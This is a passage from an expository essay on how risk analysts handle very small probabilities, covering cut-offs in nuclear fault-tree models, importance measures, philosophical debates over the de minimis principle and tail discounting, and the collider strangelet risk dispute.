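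Another rule sets a minimum probability for chains of human errors. If an accident requires three mistakes and an analyst gives each a 1% chance, multiplying them gives 1 in 1 million. But the same confusion, stress or illness could cause all three. Drouin and colleagues therefore advise against using a combined probability below 1 in 100,000 for the human errors in a sequence, unless a detailed study of how the errors depend on one another justifies it. Forecasters could use a similar minimum for long chains of human decisions, although 1 in 100,000 applies to trained reactor operators and may be much too low for governments in a crisis.

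### Branches that are small only because of a safeguard

A branch may be negligible because something is holding it back. Two *importance measures* separate an event's present contribution to the risk from what would happen if it became certain:

Fussell–Vesely importance = (total − total if the event cannot happen) / total

risk achievement worth = total if the event is certain / total

Unlike the sensitivity measures discussed earlier, risk achievement worth deliberately moves an input far outside its plausible range.

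Suppose we add to the invented example a route D that cannot occur together with the others. A dangerous situation has a 20% chance of arising, but it leads to catastrophe only if a safeguard fails, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Route D therefore adds 0.02 percentage points, raising the total from 6% to 6.02%. The safeguard's failure has a Fussell–Vesely importance of only 0.3%. But if the safeguard were certain to fail, the total would be 26%, so the failure's risk achievement worth is 4.3.

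An analyst who wants to know whether the total is above a threshold can drop route D unless the threshold lies between 6% and 6.02%. But an official deciding whether to stop paying for the safeguard needs route D in the model, because without that route the safeguard would have a risk achievement worth of 1 and look useless.

For this reason, Drouin and colleagues tell analysts to check earlier screening decisions before using a model for a new purpose. Their example is a plant whose risk model leaves out tornadoes because barriers protect the plant from flying debris. If workers temporarily move a barrier, that reason no longer applies.

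Cut-offs cause the same problem on a larger scale. Programs usually calculate importance measures from the cut sets that remain after the cut-off. At a meeting recorded in the NRC's *Official Transcript of Proceedings* (2007), Steve Epstein explained that a component may appear in hundreds of combinations that are each too small to keep. To find its true risk achievement worth, the program would have to assume the component had failed and generate the cut sets again.

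In Choi and Cho's simulation, a cut-off of 10⁻⁸ made the total only about 1% too low. But correcting for the missing cut sets raised the risk achievement worth of one component failure from 8.5 to 11.1, an increase of 31%. This error is probably not typical, because they listed events for which the cut-off made a large difference to a related measure. Other errors in the list were much smaller, and one figure rose only from 8.9 to 9.0.

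The ranking of components can also change each time an analyst lowers the cut-off, even after the total has settled. *Notes on Computational Uncertainties* describes this as chaotic. Duflot, Bérenguer and colleagues (2009) argue in *A min cut-set-wise truncation procedure for importance measures computation* that analysts have to re-examine methods that were designed to choose cut-offs for the total.

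These errors can affect decisions. In *Analysis of truncation limit in probabilistic safety assessment* (2005), Čepin found that models with many possible failures need lower cut-offs than the guidance of the time recommended. He warned that a change to a plant's equipment could appear acceptable under the NRC's rules when a lower cut-off would show that it was not. The stricter method in his earlier paper, *Method for Setting up the Truncation Limit of Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2004), reduced the errors in some examples by more than a factor of ten.

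### Comparing shortcuts with exact results

Measuring the full error of a shortcut requires an exact answer to compare it with. Epstein and Antoine Rauzy obtained exact answers for a large reactor model with *binary decision diagrams*, which divide the possibilities according to whether each component works or fails, so the program does not need a cut-off. They first published the comparison in *Can we trust PRA?* (2005).

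Their model covered 181 sequences of events that could follow if a Japanese nuclear plant lost its outside power supply. Epstein told the NRC's advisers in 2007 that the usual method had put the probability too low for 53 of them and too high for 128. For nine sequences, the estimate was between 50% and 100% below the exact value.

The underestimates came partly from the cut-off. The overestimates came partly from adding the probabilities of cut sets, as the usual method does, as if no two could occur together. Suppose a system fails if at least three of its six parts fail, and each part has an independent 10% chance of failing. There are 20 possible groups of three, each with a 0.1% probability of failing, so adding them gives 2%. The exact probability is 1.585%. The sum is higher because it counts some cases more than once. If four parts fail, for example, it counts that case four times,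 once for each group of three among them.

This comparison shows that the usual method can be badly wrong about individual sequences, but it is weaker evidence about the plant's total risk. John Stetkar, one of the advisers, asked whether the sequences with the largest errors were extremely rare, and Epstein could not remember. If they were, the errors may have had little effect on the total. Epstein and Rauzy caution against drawing firm conclusions from one model.

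Nusbaumer (2007), in *Analytical Solutions of Linked Fault Tree Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, made a similar comparison for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland. The usual method was accurate for accidents that began inside the plant but not for external events such as earthquakes, where failure probabilities are much higher. A strong earthquake can make several failures likely at once, so cut sets overlap more often, and systems not listed as failed are no longer almost certain to work. In Knudsen and colleagues' example, where each part has a 30% chance of failing, assuming that such systems are almost certain to work contributes to a total of 0.944 instead of the correct 0.710.

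Estimates of global catastrophe look more like the earthquake case than the ordinary one, since many of their steps have probabilities of 20% or more. Overlaps and omitted combinations may therefore not be negligible, even though they often are in reactor studies. A computer can easily handle a model with a few dozen routes, so there is rarely a practical reason to delete any of them. An analyst who wants a shorter list can group the small routes into one branch, which keeps their expected loss in the total.

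## May very small probabilities be ignored on principle?

Under the dismissal test, an analyst drops a branch only after showing that it cannot change the decision. The *de minimis principle* instead allows a decision-maker to ignore any outcome that is improbable enough, however much harm it would do. The two rules can conflict. Suppose a route to catastrophe has a probability of 1 in a million and would kill 8 billion people. It adds 8,000 expected deaths, which could change the choice between two safety measures, so the dismissal test may require the analyst to keep it. A de minimis threshold of 1 in 100,000 would allow the analyst to ignore it.

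### Pascal's mugging

The main argument for such a threshold is that tiny probabilities of enormous gains or losses can otherwise determine a decision. The standard example is *Pascal's mugging*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009. A stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life. If Pascal thinks the stranger has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of keeping the promise, the expected gain is 1,000 happy days, so he should pay.

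If Pascal thinks the chance is smaller, the stranger can keep raising the offer until paying has a positive expected value, as Kosonen (2022) explains in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. This assumes that the value of extra days has no limit and that Pascal's confidence doesn't fall as fast as the promises grow. A threat of enormous harm would work the same way.

In the eighteenth century, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring small probabilities in response to the *St. Petersburg game*, in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads and wins $2ⁿ if that takes n flips. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected prize (1/2 × $2, 1/4 × $4 and so on), so the expected prize is infinite, although three-quarters of games pay $4 or less. If we ignore every outcome with a probability below 1 in 10,000, the game is worth about $13.

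Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake, because people who always maximise expected utility will, in some situations, needlessly end up poor and close to death. Nicholas Smith (2014) made the weaker claim that doing so is rationally permissible but not required. Smith was mainly concerned with games with infinitely many outcomes, and according to Kosonen he allows that the threshold for ignoring probabilities might not apply to choices with finitely many. The invented example has only 22 routes and a branch for no catastrophe, so his defence may not support ignoring any of the routes.

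Kosonen lists three thresholds that people have proposed:

| Proposed by | Threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a man of 56 dies within a day |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between the daily risks of death for men of 47 and 37 |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | A fair coin landing tails about 50 times in a row |

Monton regards the choice of threshold as subjective. All three thresholds are below 0.05%, so none would remove a C route from the invented example. Buffon's would do so only if the same 1% were divided into more than 100 equal routes, and Monton's only if it were divided into more than about 20 trillion. A threshold as low as Monton's is therefore unlikely to cause trouble in a practical risk estimate, but it would also rarely reduce the number of scenarios to add up.

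The mugging is also a weaker reason for ignoring catastrophes than it seems, because it works only if the stranger can raise the stakes without limit. If a disaster can kill at most 8 billion people, a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of it adds less than 0.00001 expected deaths. The problem remains only for someone who also counts future generations or other losses with no obvious limit.

### Which risks to count together

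In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue that no single threshold is right in every context. The philosopher Martin Peterson had written that nobody seems to doubt that a lifetime risk of 1 in a trillion is negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson point out that if 10²⁰ people each faced that risk, about 100 million of them would die.

A defender of ignoring probabilities below some threshold could let the threshold depend on how many people are exposed, but somebody then has to decide which people to count together. Suppose a chemical gives each person a 1 in a million chance of dying. In a town of 10,000 people, the chance that anyone dies is only 1%, and the town council might accept the risk as negligible. If 1,000 such towns do the same, about 10 people will die, and the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 22,000.

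Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that the principle has to apply to the whole population, including people exposed in the future. A regulator would then have to predict the long-term effects of the chemical and of others not yet in use. This is far beyond what anyone can do, and requiring it defeats the purpose of a rule meant to save effort.

According to *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022), Terje Aven and co-author Seif have defended the principle as a useful way to handle risk in practice. It can be useful for screening, provided the ignored risks are also small in total.

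Dividing a catastrophe into routes creates the same problem as dividing a population into towns. A cut-off of 0.1% keeps the C routes if they are listed on one line but removes them if they are listed on twenty. Some versions of the principle apply the threshold to expected loss instead of probability, but the problem remains. A threshold of 5 million expected deaths would keep the C routes as a group but remove them if they were listed singly, at 4 million each.

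Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists this dependence on description as one of four drawbacks of excluding improbable states. The other three also appear in the example. An analyst who has excluded the C routes will see no benefit in making them ten times less likely, or in reducing the deaths they would cause from 8 billion to 1 billion. The analyst will also refuse any bet that pays out if an excluded event happens, however good the odds.

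In some cases, every outcome has a probability below the threshold. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a game that pays a randomly chosen whole number of dollars, from −1 to some very large number. If the highest prize is $9,998, there are 10,000 equally likely outcomes, and the average payout is almost $5,000. The player can lose at most $1, so the game is clearly worth playing. But each outcome has a probability of 0.01%, so a threshold of 0.1% would exclude them all.

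A risk can also be divided over time. Suppose a laboratory runs an experiment every day with a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster. Each day's risk is below Buffon's threshold, but over 100,000 days the chance of disaster is 63%. In *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016), Yoaav Isaacs objected that discounting small probabilities goes wrong over a series of choices. According to Kosonen, Smith and Monton replied that relevantly similar choices should be evaluated together.

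That reply gives the right answer for the laboratory, but it is also a rule for grouping risks. If twenty laboratories each run a different dangerous experiment once, a decision-maker must still judge whether the experiments are similar enough to count as one risk.

### Is there a correct description?

A defender of thresholds could say that there is one right way to list the outcomes. The most natural candidate, which Kosonen considers, is to treat two outcomes as different only if the decision-maker prefers one to the other. For someone who cares only about the number of deaths, the twenty C routes would then count as a single outcome with a probability of 1%, and a cut-off of 0.1% would keep it.

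This works only because the C routes have exactly the same death toll. If one killed 8 billion people, the next 7.99 billion, and so on, a person who cares about every life would have to treat them as twenty separate outcomes and ignore them all. Differences that hardly matter to anyone would then decide whether an analyst counted most of the expected loss. The rule also fails in Pruss's game because a player prefers each prize to the one below it.

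Another approach is to compare the available options and separate two possible states of the world only when the difference affects one of those options. Kosonen shows that this can lead to circular preferences. Suppose a computer picks a whole number from 1 to 100 and we ignore probabilities below 2%:

| Option | Number 1 | Number 2 | Numbers 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
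| B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

When we compare A and B, numbers 1 and 2 form one state with a probability of 2%, which is just large enough to count. A is therefore worth $20 on average and beats B. When we compare B and C, number 1 is a separate state with a probability of 1%, so we ignore it and B beats C by $10 to $1. When we compare C and A, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states, so we ignore both and C beats A by $1 to nothing. These rankings form a cycle.

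Even with an agreed list of scenarios, completely ignoring very small probabilities violates *statewise dominance*, the rule that we should prefer an option that is at least as good in every possible state and better in some. Lundgren and Stefánsson give the example of two playground paints that are identical except that one has an extremely small chance of causing cancer. If we ignore that chance completely, the paints are equally good, even though the one that might cause cancer is never better and could be worse.

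Using small probabilities only to break ties would solve the case of the paints, but Kosonen found a case that it does not solve. One option has a 50% chance of $10 and a 1% chance of $100. Another has a 49% chance of $10 and a 2% chance of $100. The second is plainly better, because it pays $100 instead of $10 in one state and the same as the first in all others. If we ignore outcomes with a probability below 3% and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, the first option is worth $5.05 and the second $5.00. These values are not tied, so we would choose the worse option.

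In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith (2022) replaces the probability threshold with an idea of risk based on how abnormal an event would be. This might change which outcomes we ignore, but *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* objects that the problem with the paints remains. If we ignore the cancer because it would be abnormal, we still have no reason to choose the safer paint.

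### Cutting off the tail

A more promising rule limits the total probability that a decision-maker may ignore. In *tail discounting*, we rank outcomes from worst to best, remove a fixed amount of probability from each end, and rescale what is left. If an outcome has more probability than we still need to remove, we remove only part of its probability.

In the invented example, the C routes are the worst outcome, followed by routes A and B and then by no catastrophe. If we remove 0.1% from each end, the C routes keep 0.9% of their 1%, and routes A and B keep their full 5%:

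(0.009 × 8 billion + 0.05 × 1 billion) / 0.998 = 122 million expected deaths

This calculation uses only the total probability of each death toll, so listing the C routes on one line or on twenty makes no difference. If their death tolls differed slightly, the result would change only slightly. Kosonen shows that tail discounting also avoids the mistake in the example with the $100 prizes, because it ranks the options as tied, and comparing their full expected values can break the tie correctly.

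The cost is that this rule always removes the worst outcomes first:

| Probability removed from each end | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| None | 130 million |
| 0.1% | 122 million |
| 0.5% | 91 million |
| 1% | 51 million |

With 1% removed, the estimate leaves out human extinction altogether, even though the rule no longer depends on how the analyst lists the routes.

The importance of a new danger also depends on unrelated dangers. Suppose that, in the invented example, we remove 1% from each end and scientists discover another route with a 0.05% chance of killing 8 billion people. The new route adds about 4 million expected deaths, because the C routes already fill the part we ignore. Without the C routes, it would add only about half a million, as though it would kill 1 billion people instead of 8 billion. It seems wrong that reducing one risk of extinction should make another less worth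 preventing.

Kosonen notes a similar oddity in Pascal's case. Under tail discounting, Pascal should pay the stranger if he already has a reasonable chance of an equally good outcome for some unrelated reason, such as going to heaven. We can avoid this by ranking options only by what they change compared with doing nothing. But Kosonen points out that such a rule must sometimes rank one option above another that has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some.

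A more serious problem is that tail discounting can recommend a plan that nobody would want to carry out. In an example adapted from Kosonen, you have a 98% chance of gaining $1 and a 2% chance of having to choose between two options. Option A changes nothing, while option B gives you an even chance of gaining $1 or losing $1 million.

If the choice arises, you will obviously take A. But suppose you have to plan ahead, and you ignore the best 1% and worst 1% of outcomes. A plan to take B has a 99% chance of gaining $1 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million. You ignore the loss, so the plan looks like a certain gain of $1. A plan to take A has a 2% chance of no gain, and you ignore only half of that chance, so the plan looks worth only 99 cents. You would therefore plan to take B, however large the loss was.

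Ignoring very small probabilities on principle violates the *independence* axiom of expected utility theory, which says that if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a chance of A to the same chance of B when everything else is equal. It also makes you vulnerable to a *money pump*, a series of trades in which you predictably lose money. If you start with B but know that you will later switch to A, you will pay a small fee now to be locked into B, which you could have kept for free by refusing to switch.

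You could save the fee by resolving to stick with B, but then you would be accepting an even chance of losing $1 million when you could avoid it for free. Kosonen thinks no reasonable theory would recommend this. She adds that the reply to Isaacs about grouping similar choices does not help here.

Even if nobody offers a government the trades needed to exploit it with a money pump, it could face the same conflict in its safety planning. If a warning sign has a 2% chance of appearing, and extinction has a 50% chance of following it, the government would ignore that 1% risk when writing its plan but treat the same danger as an emergency once the warning appeared.

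### Timid and reckless rules

Rejecting every threshold also has drawbacks. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes someone on their deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 99.8%, and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by 10 and its probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the chance of getting anything is less than 1 in 10²¹.

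Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such deals must have one of three unattractive features:

- A *reckless* theory gives up something certain, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something sufficiently better.
- A *timid* theory sometimes refuses an arbitrarily large increase in a reward in order to avoid a tiny decrease in its probability.
- A *non-transitive* theory can prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

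Maximizing expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit, while ignoring probabilities below a threshold is timid. With Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, the dying person would accept the first 9,205 trades and refuse the next one, whatever the devil offered. They would still have exchanged a certain year of life for a chance of about 1 in 10,000. The threshold therefore limits the number of trades but does not prevent a bet that looks very bad.

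The same choice arises for losses. On a reckless theory, we should accept many years of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently longer period of it. On a timid theory, we should refuse to reduce suffering enormously if doing so made it very slightly more likely. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity especially hard to defend here. A limit on value could explain it, but additional years of suffering do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

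Recklessness leads to trouble when the stakes are infinite, because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs every finite reward. These arguments show that small probabilities can cause a paradox, but they don't support any particular threshold for ignoring them. They also have little bearing on a decision about deaths among 8 billion people, where the stakes have a limit and nobody can repeat the devil's offers indefinitely.

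### Splitting outcomes in prospect theory

Psychologists trying to describe how people actually make choices met the grouping problem too. In the original version of *prospect theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people multiply the subjective value v of each outcome by a decision weight w that depends on its probability:

value = w(p₁)v(x₁) + w(p₂)v(x₂) + … + w(pₙ)v(xₙ)

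People typically give small probabilities more weight than they should. Suppose, for illustration, that they give a 1% chance a weight of 4% and a 0.05% chance a weight of 0.5%. The C routes then have a weight of 4% if listed on one line and 20 × 0.5% = 10% if split across twenty. Splitting the routes makes them seem more important here, whereas with a cut-off it makes them disappear. Kahneman and Tversky assumed that people first merge identical outcomes, but merging would not prevent this effect if the death tolls differed slightly.

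Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested for this effect in experiments published in 1993. People gave more weight to an event with a good result when the experimenters described it as two separate events with that result. This *event-splitting effect* resembles what happened when people saw one branch of a fault tree divided into two, although Starmer and Sugden told people the probabilities and only asked them to choose.

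Tversky and Kahneman's later version, *cumulative prospect theory* (1992), removes the dependence on splitting. It ranks losses from worst to least bad and gives each one the weight:

w(chance of a loss at least this bad) − w(chance of a worse loss)

When we add these weights for the twenty C routes, the middle terms cancel, leaving w(1%) − w(0), which is 4% however many lines there are. Tail discounting avoids the grouping problem because it also depends on the total probability of doing at least that badly. But if people do respond to splitting, a theory that rules this out describes them less accurately, even though it is more consistent.

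### 120 expected deaths from a collider

Physicists had a practical dispute about small probabilities before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened. Two groups examined whether it could produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would start a runaway reaction and consume the Earth. Both found theoretical reasons to think it could not. They also used the survival of the Moon and the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate upper limits on the risk.

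Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied these limits by the world's population, then about 6 billion:

| Assessment | Upper limit on the risk over ten years | Upper limit on expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Dar and colleagues, main limit | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Busza and colleagues, most cautious limit | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Dar and colleagues had called their limit "safe and stringent". Kent replied that nobody would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. A 1 in 50 million chance of killing everybody is at least as bad, on the usual assumption that society should be at least as averse to one huge loss as to many small ones. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a safety panel at CERN, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population.

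Kent uses the product to test whether the upper limit is reassuring on its own, by asking whether we would go ahead if we knew the risk was that high. His calculation is sound for this purpose, and works the same way as the upper limit U in the dismissal test. It would be misleading as a forecast, because an upper limit is not an estimate. Kent says that the true risk could be zero, and is exactly zero if current theory is right.

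Someone could still defend the physicists with a de minimis threshold, but whether that worked would depend on the threshold. The risk would fall below Buffon's at either limit, below Condorcet's only at the lower limit, and below Monton's at neither.

Dar and colleagues also wrote that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. This is a real case of Isaacs's problem, because at a risk of 1 in 50 million per decade, a catastrophe during that time would be more likely than not. Busza and colleagues at first described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving a comfortable margin of error. After Kent's criticism, they removed such remarks and said they were not trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable.

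Kent then considered how low a risk limit should be. British policy on nuclear waste required a risk below about 1 in a million per year for accidents that might kill around five people. Applying the same standard to the whole world gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. If we also count perhaps 10¹⁷ future lives, the limit falls to 10⁻²² per year.

Kent discusses the objections that these limits ignore the benefits of research, which might include discoveries that save many lives, and that they could make much ordinary activity impossible. Some people involved in the collider decisions suggested that an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly 1 in a billion per year. Kent is unconvinced, because a large risk that we already face does not justify adding an avoidable one. He accepts that benefits can outweigh a risk, but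 they do not make the risk negligible.

The figure of 10⁻²² raises a different difficulty, because no experiment or safety argument could establish a probability that low. *An epistemic defense of rounding down*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, argues that there are sometimes good reasons to round such probabilities down to zero. If the evidence cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁵ from 10⁻²², it is sensible not to let a decision depend on which number somebody writes down. But the risk could also be much larger, because the chance that a safety argument is flawed is usually far above either figure.
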